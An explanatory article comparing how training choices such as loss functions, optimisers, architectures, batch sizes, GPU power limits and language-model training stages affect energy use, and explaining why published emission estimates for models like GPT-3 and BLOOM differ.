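If an object covers 100 pixels and the network marks 80 pixels with full confidence, 60 of them correctly, the Dice overlap is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67, so the loss is 0.33. According to *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it* (2023), researchers in medical imaging often use Dice loss alone or add it to cross-entropy. Badar and colleagues combined the two because training with Dice alone gave much worse results.

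Boundary label relaxation penalises predictions less where two regions meet. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the summed probabilities of all the classes found in the 3 × 3 square around a pixel. If a pixel on a kerb gets 0.5 for road and 0.4 for pavement, its loss is 0.11 instead of 0.69.

To save time, Badar and colleagues measured the GPU's energy for 10 epochs and scaled it up to the full run of 1,000 epochs for Cityscapes (street scenes) or 60 for COCO-Stuff (everyday photographs). They used the same number of epochs for every loss on each dataset, so the comparison leaves out any effect of the loss on how fast the network learns. The table gives energy in megajoules (1 MJ is 0.28 kWh) and the validation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

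| Training choice | Cityscapes energy | Score | COCO-Stuff energy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (baseline) | 19.6 MJ | 69.3% | 65.8 MJ | 27.1% |
| Focal loss | 20.8 MJ (+6%) | 68.5% | 82.7 MJ (+26%) | 27.6% |
| Cross-entropy plus Dice | 25.7 MJ (+31%) | 68.5% | 77.5 MJ (+18%) | 26.7% |
| Label relaxation | 33.7 MJ (+72%) | 67.4% | 95.2 MJ (+45%) | 24.9% |
| Baseline with half the epochs | 9.8 MJ (−50%) | 69.3% | 35.6 MJ (−46%) | 26.2% |

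All three alternatives used more energy than cross-entropy on both datasets, and only focal loss on COCO-Stuff improved the score. The Dice combination would save energy on Cityscapes only if it needed fewer than 76% of the steps cross-entropy needs, and this experiment could not test that.

### Why a loss for every pixel costs more

The arithmetic of the loss is negligible for image classification. Segmentation is different because the network produces scores for every pixel. With 19 classes, a 512 × 512 Cityscapes crop requires about 5 million scores, whereas a CIFAR-100 classifier produces 100 scores per image.

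By the A100 energy figures given earlier, moving 5 million scores to or from the GPU's main memory four times uses about 8 mJ, compared with about 54 mJ for the step's matrix arithmetic. For 100 scores, the same four transfers use less than a thousandth of a millijoule. A segmentation loss that makes several more passes over the scores can therefore add noticeably to the energy per step. Dice needs extra products and sums over all the pixels, and label relaxation also collects the labels around each pixel.

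This estimate explains the direction of the results better than their size. COCO-Stuff has larger crops than Cityscapes and about 170 classes, so it produces roughly 14 times as many scores per image, and a more complicated loss should add a larger percentage there. Focal loss did, but Dice and label relaxation added less than on Cityscapes. How efficiently each loss is coded probably matters as much as the number of scores.

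The classification results fit the expectation that the loss hardly matters. When Badar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, focal loss used 2.41 MJ, compared with 2.40 MJ for cross-entropy, and was 0.5 points less accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, focal loss used 7.68 MJ, compared with 6.89 MJ for cross-entropy, or 11% more, and was 0.6 points less accurate.

That 11% is probably noise. Two of the other techniques change only the learning rate, which adds almost no arithmetic, yet on Tiny-ImageNet they appeared to use 18% and 29% more energy than the baseline. The same two techniques stayed within 5% of the baseline on the other three datasets, so the larger differences between segmentation losses are more credible.

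### Training for half as long

Halving the epochs saved close to 50% of the energy because the researchers scaled the energy to the length of the run, so the accuracy results are more informative. On Cityscapes, the validation score, averaged over three runs, was the same after 500 epochs as after 1,000. Badar and colleagues conclude that the longer run was overfitting, or learning details of the training images that don't help with new ones. The shorter schedule lost 0.9 points on COCO-Stuff, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet.

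The learning rate in these runs declined over the whole planned length, so a run with half the schedule still reached the low rates at which a network usually makes its final gains. A long run interrupted halfway would not have reached them, so a researcher has to choose the shorter length in advance to get this benefit.

### Dice against focal loss

Testi, Clissa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cell Counting through MLOps*, found a much larger gap in energy use between two losses. They trained a network to find neurons in 283 microscope images of rodent brain tissue, once with Dice loss and once with focal loss, with the other settings unchanged. CodeCarbon recorded 0.72 kWh for Dice and 0.35 kWh for focal loss, counting the GPU and CPU.

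Dice thus used 2.06 times as much energy as focal loss. In the experiments by Badar and colleagues, the ratio was 1.24 on Cityscapes and 0.94 on COCO-Stuff. The three experiments differed in several ways:

| | Cityscapes | COCO-Stuff | Cell images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice energy ÷ focal energy | 1.24 | 0.94 | 2.06 |
| Role of Dice | Added to cross-entropy | Added to cross-entropy | The training loss itself |
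| Run length | 1,000 epochs | 60 epochs | Until early stopping, after at least 100 epochs |
| Part of the run measured | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | All of it |
| GPU | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 2080 Ti | T1000 |
| Repeats | None reported | None reported | Three random seeds |

The stopping rule is the most likely reason for the factor of two. In the cell experiment, CPU and GPU energy both roughly doubled with Dice, which suggests that the runs took twice as long. Slower steps are an unlikely cause because the network only separated cells from background, so it had at most two scores per pixel. The Dice runs therefore probably lasted about twice as many epochs.

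Testi and colleagues ended a run when the validation loss had not improved for 50 epochs, so the stopping point depended on the loss being tested. Focal loss shrinks almost to zero on pixels that the network already labels well, so its curve can flatten at a different point from the Dice curve even if both networks are still improving. The energy table lists no epochs or accuracy for the two losses, so we can't tell from it whether the longer Dice runs produced a better network.

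The spread between 0.94 and 2.06 shows that the relative energy use of the two losses varies. Even on the same machine with the same network, the loss that used less energy on Cityscapes used more on COCO-Stuff. The harmonic-loss experiments by Miller-Golub and colleagues had the same early-stopping problem, where a run could look efficient because it had stopped learning.

### Optimisers

The optimiser is the rule that turns the derivatives into weight updates. For *An Analysis of Optimizer Choice on Energy Efficiency and Performance* (2025), Almog trained small image classifiers with eight optimisers on three datasets, using 15 random seeds for each combination. All 360 runs were on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip, and each ended after 50 epochs, or sooner if the network had not improved for five.

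| Optimiser (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | Epochs | Emissions per run | Emissions per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamax | 66.5% | 43.5 | 18.9 mg | 0.43 mg |
| Adam | 65.1% | 39.5 | 16.8 mg | 0.43 mg |
| AdamW | 62.7% | 34.7 | 14.5 mg | 0.42 mg |
| SGD | 62.2% | 36.2 | 14.6 mg | 0.40 mg |
| Adadelta | 53.6% | 30.2 | 13.2 mg | 0.44 mg |

Across all eight optimisers, emissions per epoch varied by only 11%, while emissions per run varied by 43%, about as much as the number of epochs did. The optimiser thus affected emissions mainly by changing the number of epochs. Adadelta had the lowest emissions and Adamax the highest, but Adadelta was 13 points less accurate.

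The CIFAR-10 figures only modestly support Almog's recommendation of AdamW as the default for researchers concerned about emissions. Emissions varied so much between seeds that the 2.3 mg gap between AdamW and Adam is less than twice its standard error, and AdamW was 2.5 points less accurate.

The CIFAR-100 results cannot be used to compare emissions. The network was almost the same as for CIFAR-10 and ran on the same laptop, yet seven of the eight optimisers appeared to emit far less per second, with AdamW's rate about 17 times lower. Only SGD kept its normal rate, which made it look exceptionally polluting. A fault in the energy tracking explains this much better than a real drop in the laptop's power.

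Newer optimisers can change both the energy used per step and the number of steps. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, using repeated matrix multiplications to make the update approximately orthogonal. In *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), an H100 GPU using Muon processed images at 0.77 times its speed with AdamW on one dataset and 0.90 times on another. If the GPU's power stays the same, Muon saves energy only if it needs fewer than 77% of AdamW's steps on the first dataset, or fewer than 90% on the second.

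The choice of optimiser may well affect the energy used in training. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), an image generator trained mostly with Muon reached a chosen training loss after 257,000 steps, against 385,000 with AdamW, a ratio of 0.67. Each figure comes from a single run. *Muon* (2025), a paper named after the optimiser, reports that Muon reached any given loss with 48–52% of the FLOPs that AdamW needed. These results compare steps and FLOPs, and neither paper's result is a measurement of energy.

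*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison in which both optimisers saw the same amount of data. When they were compared on training time instead, Muon led on the image models and AdamW on the language models, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time.

### Architecture, hardware and image size

The largest saving in these studies came from changing the network. In *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (2027, online May 2026), del Rey, Cruz and colleagues trained five image networks 30 times each on a desktop computer and on a server. On the desktop, MobileNet V2, designed for phones, used 80.68% less energy per image than VGG-16, an older and much heavier network. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one measure of accuracy,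 was about 0.97 for MobileNet V2 and 0.99 for VGG-16.

The task makes this trade look better than it would on a harder problem. The networks were pretrained on other images and only had to tell whether a chessboard square was empty. When nearly any network scores above 0.95, the smallest one is the obvious choice. The figures are also per image, so they exclude differences in how many epochs each network needs.

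VGG-16 needs about 53 times as many FLOPs per image as MobileNet V2 but used only about five times as much energy. This agrees with Tripp and colleagues' finding that FLOPs alone do not determine energy use.

The choice of network architecture accounted for 85% of the variation in energy per image, the choice of computer for 8%, and the interaction between the two for most of the rest. The server used more energy than the desktop for every network except VGG-16, even though its GPU was more powerful. In an earlier version of the study, *How to use model architecture and training environment* (del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023), the server's GPU was busy only 23% of the time with MobileNet V2 and used 0.14 joules per image. A desktop with an RTX 3070 used 44% less, and one with a GTX 750 Ti, a cheap card from 2014, used 32% less.

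In a separate experiment with another network, Inception V3, the researchers varied image size and batch size. Training on images of 224 × 224 pixels used nearly four times as much energy as training on images of 75 × 75, and image size explained 95% of the variation in energy, compared with 3% for batch size. Badar and colleagues started training on images an eighth of the normal size and enlarged them in stages, which cut energy use by 59% on Cityscapes but lowered the score by 4.8 points.

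### Batch size and learning rate

Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Training*, tested 16 combinations of batch size (64 to 4,096) and learning rate (0.0001 to 0.1) on three kinds of GPU. The two tasks were identifying people in photographs and recognising physical activities from motion sensors. The worst combination usually consumed more than five times as much energy as the best.

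Batch size determined most of the energy per epoch, while the learning rate had almost no effect on it but changed the number of epochs. A rate of 0.1 was too high for the networks to learn properly, and 0.0001 was so low that training took much longer. Small batches wasted energy on the sensor data because each one gave the GPU too little work to keep it busy, but for the photographs the smallest batch used the least energy per epoch.

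Geißler and colleagues let early stopping begin only after accuracy had reached 0.8, so that a failed run would not appear to use little energy. The networks still didn't all reach the same final accuracy, and each run continued for 40 epochs without improvement before it stopped, so the figures don't exactly measure the energy needed to reach a target accuracy. The factor of five also includes settings that an experienced researcher would quickly reject.

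*Zeus* (You, Chung and Chowdhury, 2022) made a stricter comparison, measuring the energy needed to train each of six networks to a fixed accuracy on NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The networks were for tasks such as speech recognition and image classification. The comparison led to a tool, also called Zeus, that automatically sets the batch size and the GPU's power limit.

The best batch size used between 3.4% and 65.0% less energy than the default, depending on the network. The default was the size in the original publication or, if there was none, the largest that reliably reached the target.

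### Power limits

You and colleagues also varied the GPU's power limit from 100 to 250 watts. The best limit alone saved 3.0–31.5% of the energy, and the best combination of limit and batch size saved 23.8–74.7%. For a speech recognition network, training was fastest with a batch size of 48 at 250 watts, but used the least energy with a batch size of 32 at 100 watts.

A lower power limit makes the chip reduce its clock frequency, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. The power used for computing is roughly proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage, so it falls faster than the speed. Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts, of which 80 is static power. If the frequency drops by 20% and the voltage by 10%, the other 320 watts fall to 207, for a total of 287 watts. The run takes at most 25% longer, so it uses about 10% less energy. If the limit is too low, the extra static energy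 used over the longer run outweighs the saving.

Zeus takes advantage of the fact that a power limit changes the speed of the calculations but not their results. The number of epochs needed to reach the target therefore depends on the batch size and not on the limit. During the first epoch, Zeus tries each limit on a slice of the training data and keeps the best. It has to learn the best batch size over repeated training jobs, partly because the time to reach a target can vary by up to 14% between identical runs. The user decides how much to value energy over time by choosing a number a between 0 and 1, and Zeus minimises:

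cost = a × energy to target + (1 − a) × maximum power × time to target

When training runs on many GPUs, slowing all of them down can waste energy, because if one phase takes longer, the GPUs waiting for it also draw power for longer (*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Perseus, a successor to Zeus, slows only the calculations that no other GPU is waiting for. In *Kareus*, Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) tested Perseus with a language model of 1.7 billion weights on 16 A100s. It cut the energy per step by 7%, from 26,745 to 24,905 joules, and each step still took 5.60 seconds.

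Perseus could not reduce the static energy, which made up 20% of the original total. Wu and colleagues built Kareus to reduce both static and dynamic energy by overlapping calculation with communication between GPUs and choosing the clock frequency at the same time. Across 14 tests, some of them simulating larger systems, it used up to 28.3% less energy than Perseus for the same training time. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, extended automatic tuning to other settings, such as the network's design, but mainly to reduce energy use after training.

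### Ranking the choices

The table orders the choices by the largest effect in these experiments, expressed as the higher energy figure divided by the lower.

| Choice | Largest ratio | Energy measure | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (VGG-16 or MobileNet V2) | 5.2 | Per image | F1 about 0.02 lower with MobileNet V2 |
| Batch size and learning rate together | About 5 | Per run | Similar, with a floor of 0.8 for early stopping |
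| Batch size, default or best | 2.9 | To target | Same target |
| Full or half the epochs | 2.0 | Per run | 0 to 1.4 points lower with half |
| Segmentation loss | 1.7 | Per step | 1.9 points lower with the costlier loss |
| Power limit, highest or best | 1.5 | To target | Same target |
| Optimiser | 1.4 | Per run | 13 points lower with the cheapest |
| Image classification loss | 1.1 | Per step | 0.6 points lower with the costlier loss |

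The exact order is unreliable because the ratios depend on which options the researchers included. The very inefficient VGG-16 makes architecture look important, and Geißler and colleagues compared the best setting with the worst, while You and colleagues compared it with a reasonable default. Rankings within a single study are more reliable. Batch size had a larger maximum effect than the power limit in You and colleagues' study, and architecture mattered more than the computer in del Rey and colleagues' study. Badar and colleagues found that halving the epochs on Cityscapes changed energy use by a factor of 2.0, compared with 1.7 for switching to the loss that used the most energy.

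Of the training choices compared, the loss function has the weakest evidence for saving energy. Alternative losses at best matched cross-entropy's energy use per step, so any saving would have to come from faster learning, which those experiments did not measure. For image classifiers, the effect per step was too small to distinguish from noise. For segmentation, an energy-intensive loss could cancel out the saving from a well-chosen power limit.

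Researchers can combine these changes. A power limit doesn't change the number of training steps, so its saving compounds with that of a shorter schedule. Halving the epochs and then saving 20% through the power limit would bring a run down to 40% of its original energy. Batch size and learning rate need to be tuned together because changing one can alter the best value of the other, and every trial run uses more energy.

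## How much energy do the successive stages of training a language model use?

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. The stages use different amounts of energy mainly because they process very different amounts of text, and because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the text it learns from.

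### Next-word prediction

During the pretraining stage, the software splits a passage into word pieces called tokens, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all positions. The text already contains the right answers, so one forward pass over 8,192 tokens produces thousands of predictions that can be scored. By the earlier estimate, the matrix arithmetic of the forward and backward passes for the smallest Llama 3 uses about 34 mJ per token on an A100. This small amount adds up because large models train on trillions of tokens.

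### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it usually covers only the answer's tokens. Each token needs the same forward and backward passes as in pretraining, but SFT uses less energy because it processes much less text.

Model size matters as much in fine-tuning as in pretraining. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, fine-tuning a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights took 46 minutes and 0.26 kWh, while fine-tuning one with 14 billion weights took nearly eight hours and 2.75 kWh. Average power was similar in both runs, at about 330 and 355 watts, so nearly all the difference in energy came from the running time.

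### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss for learning from pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻):

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the loss falls to 0.47 when β = 0.1.

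Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a forward and a backward pass on both answers in a pair, plus a forward pass on both by a frozen copy of the model. If a backward pass takes as much arithmetic as two forward passes, DPO needs the equivalent of eight forward passes per pair, while SFT on two answers of the same length needs six. DPO therefore uses about a third more arithmetic per token than SFT, but developers usually use less text for it. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports that, for each of two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, SFT emitted 61 kg of CO2 and DPO emitted 11 to 12 kg.

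### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model generates several answers to each prompt, a program or another model gives each answer a score r, and the software compares the score with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

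If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, A is 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, up to a limit per update. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, removed such groups from training, but the GPUs had already used energy to generate them.

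Generating text uses far more energy per token than training on it, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each one. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and at the A100's memory figure, reading them once uses about 6.7 joules. Generating 64 answers in parallel spreads that energy over 64 tokens, or about 0.1 joules each. A training pass spreads one reading over thousands of tokens. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) gives the same explanation for its finding that generation was much slower than a forward and backward pass.

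According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers also often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with older methods such as PPO, because each score has meaning only relative to the others. Even a small run in *Learning to Refine* (2025) generated 2,048 attempts per update, 16 for each of 128 questions. The run took 11.5 hours on one H100 and used 4.6 kWh, an average of 400 watts.

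Scoring may add a little energy use or a lot, depending on how the output is checked. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) notes that checking a mathematical answer against the known solution usually takes much less computation than a forward pass. Essays and research reports can't be checked this way, so developers use other language models as judges. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe this judging as an additional inference workload, which they ran at the same time as text generation and training.

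### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed energy accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion weights. Both sizes come in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimated the energy used in every stage. The models trained on H100 GPUs in Texas, and the researchers recorded GPU power several times a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, and by a PUE of 1.2. To calculate emissions, they used the local power company's figure of 332 grams of CO2 per kWh.

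The table shows the final runs for the 32-billion-weight model. The last column gives each stage's energy use per training token.

| Stage | Energy | Emissions | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,423 MWh | 472 t | 0.9 J |
| Mid-training on selected text (two runs) | 41 MWh | 13 t | 0.7 J |
| Training on long texts | 27 MWh | 9 t | 1.0 J |
| SFT on reasoning examples (two runs) | 25 MWh | 8 t | 2.0 J |
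| Think: DPO | 0.5 MWh | 0.2 t | not available |
| Think: reinforcement learning | 98 MWh | 33 t | 19 J |
| Instruct: SFT | 0.9 MWh | 0.3 t | 1.9 J |
| Instruct: DPO | 0.4 MWh | 0.1 t | not available |
| Instruct: reinforcement learning | 4.3 MWh | 1.4 t | 28 J |

Both versions share the stages in the first four rows. Pretraining, mid-training and long-text training all use next-word prediction and similar amounts of energy per token. SFT appears to use twice as much, but Ettinger and colleagues went through the SFT data twice. If the published token counts cover only one pass, SFT used about 1 joule per token, close to the figure for pretraining.

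Reinforcement learning used about 20 times as much energy per token as pretraining. For the Think model, generating text accounted for 88% of this energy, and training on the text used only 2.3 joules per token. Even that figure includes idle time, because the GPUs that updated the weights spent about 75% of the time waiting for new answers. They drew 130–220 watts on average, compared with 620–649 in pretraining.

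These figures have two weaknesses. The generation energy in all four reinforcement-learning runs equals the GPU-hours multiplied by exactly 600 watts and the two overhead factors, so it is based on an assumed power rather than a measured one. If the GPUs had averaged 400 watts, as in the small run on one H100, generation would have used a third less energy. The factor of 1.74 is also accurate only if the rest of the equipment draws power in proportion to the GPUs. Fans and CPUs keep running when GPUs are idle, so the method probably understates the energy of stages with idle GPUs.

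### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

After the shared stages, the larger Think model used 98 MWh, about 17 times the Instruct model's 5.7 MWh. Nearly all of the gap comes from the amount of text. The Think model trained on 33 times as many tokens in reinforcement learning, with answers that averaged more than 10,000 tokens, though it used less energy per token. Assuming 400 watts instead of 600 in both runs would lower the ratio only to about 16.

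The ratio applies only to this pair of models, and for the smaller models it was 1.8. With the shared stages included, the larger Think model's final runs used only 6% more energy than the Instruct model's, because pretraining accounts for most of both totals.

The computing budget also limited the length of the reinforcement-learning stage. Ettinger and colleagues released one Think model after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300, when they ran out of computing time although the scores were still rising. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the balance between stages is the reverse of Olmo's, with about 17,200 GPU-hours for SFT and 763 for the released reinforcement-learning run.

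### Reducing the energy of waiting

In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, NVIDIA researchers measured GPU energy during reinforcement learning with GRPO. They divided the energy by the number of tokens the model trained on, because the length of its answers changes as it learns, so the amount of work per step varies. The figures include the energy GPUs use while waiting, but not the energy used by CPUs, networking or cooling.

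Lowering GPU clock speeds saved the most energy when separate groups of H100s handled generation and training, because one group often waits for the other. With 8 GPUs generating and 32 training, the best fixed clock settings for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model cut energy per token by 28% and throughput by 0.4%. Software that found the settings during a run saved 17%, after subtracting the energy used by the search. When generation and training took turns on the same GPUs, the software saved 7%. Part of the energy used in reinforcement learning therefore depends on how engineers schedule the work, and they can reduce it without changing the training objective.

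### Development

Before a final run, developers test data mixtures, settings and designs in development runs, some of which fail. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, were the first to publish how much energy this work uses for language models. For a series of models with up to 13 billion weights, 813 development runs used 459 MWh and emitted 159 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, while the final runs used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tonnes. Development thus used about half as much energy as final training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes development and final training as approximately equal, which doesn't match these figures.

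Both totals are too low, because the researchers counted only GPU power and the PUE. They also aren't cleanly separated, because the total for the final runs includes 84 MWh used to train six unreleased models for internal experiments.

Developing Olmo 3 produced 2,757 tonnes of carbon emissions, compared with 647 tonnes for the final runs. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours, up from about 41% in the earlier series.

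| Olmo 3 stage | GPU-hours, all runs | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| SFT | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| DPO | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

Each added stage has its own settings to search, and the final post-training runs are short, so experiments easily use more compute than the final runs. A stage can therefore need a lot of compute even when its training objective needs little. DPO's final runs took about 1,900 GPU-hours across all four models, but the experiments took 65,000.

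The team also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, to generate synthetic examples for post-training. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes, more than all the final runs together, although they applied the Texas site's carbon intensity rather than Tennessee's.

### Comparing objectives instead of stages

These figures show how much energy each stage used, but they are weak evidence of how the training objective affects energy use. The data, the length of the texts, the number of tokens and the division of work among GPUs all changed along with the objective from one Olmo stage to the next. Comparing energy per token corrects for the number of tokens but not for the other changes.

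The comparison is harder still because other models wrote the reasoning examples for SFT and the answer pairs for DPO. Reinforcement learning needs fresh text from the current model at every step, and the energy used to generate that text is counted in the training run. For SFT and DPO, the energy used to generate the data is counted under data generation, or not at all if developers download a dataset that someone else has made.

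The stages are not interchangeable. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on another model's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse, while DPO on pairs that contrasted the same kind of text with weaker answers improved it. Reinforcement learning then added 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and 5 to 6 points on two reasoning tests. If no amount of SFT can reach a given score, its low energy per token is irrelevant.

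*TUR-DPO* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. On the same eight A100s, reaching a 65% win rate on a test of chat answers took 48 GPU-hours with DPO and 67 with PPO, including the time PPO spent generating text. This 40% gap is much smaller than the 20-fold gap per token in Olmo 3, but the comparison covers GPU time rather than energy and does not involve long reasoning.

Another approach is to fix the total computation and vary how much goes to each stage. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to about 28% for models with 680 million. Splits close to the best one gave similar results, and the models were tiny by current standards. If the trend continued at larger sizes, the most efficient way to train a reasoning model would be to put a growing share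 of the computation into reinforcement learning, which uses the most energy per token.

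## Why do published estimates for large models differ so much?

The Olmo 3 team based its figures on power logs from its own GPUs. Few large models have such records, so most published figures are calculations, often by outsiders who had to guess some of the inputs. In the best-known case, two groups' estimates of the emissions from the same work differed by a factor of 88.

### The architecture search and the five cars

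Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language-processing networks. They ran each network for up to a day, sampled the power of the GPU, CPU and memory, and multiplied it by the training time reported in the original papers. They multiplied the result by a PUE of 1.58 and the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2-equivalent per kWh. For Transformer (big), a translation network with 213 million weights, the estimate was 192 pounds, or 87 kg.

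Google had also run a neural architecture search, which trains thousands of candidate networks to find a better design, and reported that it took 979 million training steps in total. A full training run of Transformer (big) takes 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues in effect treated the search as about 3,260 full runs. They estimated its emissions at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent, about five times the 126,000 pounds they listed for a car over its lifetime, including fuel.

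Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the search's emissions from the company's records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The group included the researchers who had run the search.

| Assumption | 2019 estimate | Google's records | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained in the search | Transformer (big) | Transformer (base), a smaller version | 2.3× |
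| Batch size | 32,768, on eight GPUs | 4,096, on one chip | 8× |
| Chip | P100 GPU, 189 W | TPU v2, 208 W but much faster | 3.3× |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4× |
| Carbon intensity | 0.433 kg per kWh | 0.431 kg per kWh | 1.0× |
| Total | 284 t | 3.2 t | 88× |

(Patterson and colleagues give the earlier carbon intensity as 0.423 kg, but 0.954 pounds is 0.433 kg.)

The first two rows are corrections for a misunderstanding about the search, which compared designs in small trial runs to save time. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size runs, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. Correcting this brings the total down to 15.2 tonnes. The other three rows reflect a difference in what was being estimated, since the 2019 figure was for ordinary GPUs in an average data centre and the 2021 figure was for Google's own chips and data centre. Only the factor of 18.7 in the 88-fold gap was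 therefore a mistake.

Missing information caused part of the problem. Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across several subsections of the original paper. Strubell and colleagues' table included the search on Google's TPU v2 chip and gave a running time of 32,623 hours, which was almost exactly right. They left its emissions blank because Google had not published the chip's power. At the 208 watts that Patterson and colleagues later measured, the emissions would have been 4.6 tonnes, even in an average American data centre.

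The 2019 estimate was too low for an ordinary training run. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per GPU for Transformer (big), counting everything in the rack, so training it emitted about 136 kg of CO2e rather than the estimated 87 kg.

The comparison with five cars described the search, not an ordinary run, which emitted about 1/650 as much as a car does in its lifetime. But the summary table in the 2019 paper listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". According to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), one of the paper's authors posted the table on Twitter, and *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* then repeated the number. Readers began to treat it as the footprint of training AI models in general. Nine of the 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues examined in 2025 still repeated the claim.

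Developers can also reuse the design that a search finds, although the comparison suggested that every new model needs its own search. Patterson and colleagues calculated that using this design for a single chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

An estimate of five cars' lifetime emissions is now far too low for the largest models. Meta disclosed emissions of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1, which equals the lifetime emissions of about 156 cars, using the 2019 paper's figure for a car.

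### GPT-3 and BLOOM

Patterson and colleagues also produced the standard estimate for GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had published the total number of operations, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. It also told them privately that each V100 GPU performed 24.6 trillion FLOPs per second, that the power came to 330 watts per GPU and that the data centre's PUE was 1.10. The rest is arithmetic:

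3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs ÷ 24.6 trillion per second = 3.55 million GPU-hours

3.55 million hours × 330 W × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh

The assumed chip speed strongly affects the energy estimate. A V100 can in theory perform 125 trillion FLOPs per second, so an outsider who knew only the chip's specifications might have estimated about 250 MWh for training GPT-3. Carbon intensity is the weakest input. GPT-3 was trained in a Microsoft data centre, but Patterson and colleagues applied the US average of 429 grams per kWh, which gave 552 tonnes.

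BLOOM, a model of almost the same size from 2022, trained on a French supercomputer. The grid there emitted 57 grams per kWh, largely because France relies on nuclear power. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives its energy use as 433 MWh and its emissions as 25 tonnes. Exchanging the two grids separates the effect of energy from the effect of location:

| | French grid, 57 g/kWh | US average, 429 g/kWh |
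|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1,287 MWh | 73 t | 552 t |
| BLOOM, 433 MWh | 25 t | 186 t |

Training GPT-3 emitted 22 times as much carbon as training BLOOM. It used 3.0 times as much energy, and its electricity grid emitted 7.5 times as much carbon per unit of energy. The *BLOOM* paper attributes BLOOM's lower emissions partly to more efficient hardware, since it trained on newer A100 GPUs.

Even the factor of three is not a clean comparison, because GPT-3's total includes the PUE and BLOOM's does not. Published totals for BLOOM depend on what the researchers counted:

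| BLOOM's emissions | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 24.7 t | The power used for training itself, on the French grid |
| 27 t | The same with a PUE of 1.1 |
| 30 t | The same with a factor of 1.2, probably also for PUE |
| 50.5 t | Training, other operational energy and the manufacture of the equipment |
| 183 t | A PUE of 1.1 and the US average grid |

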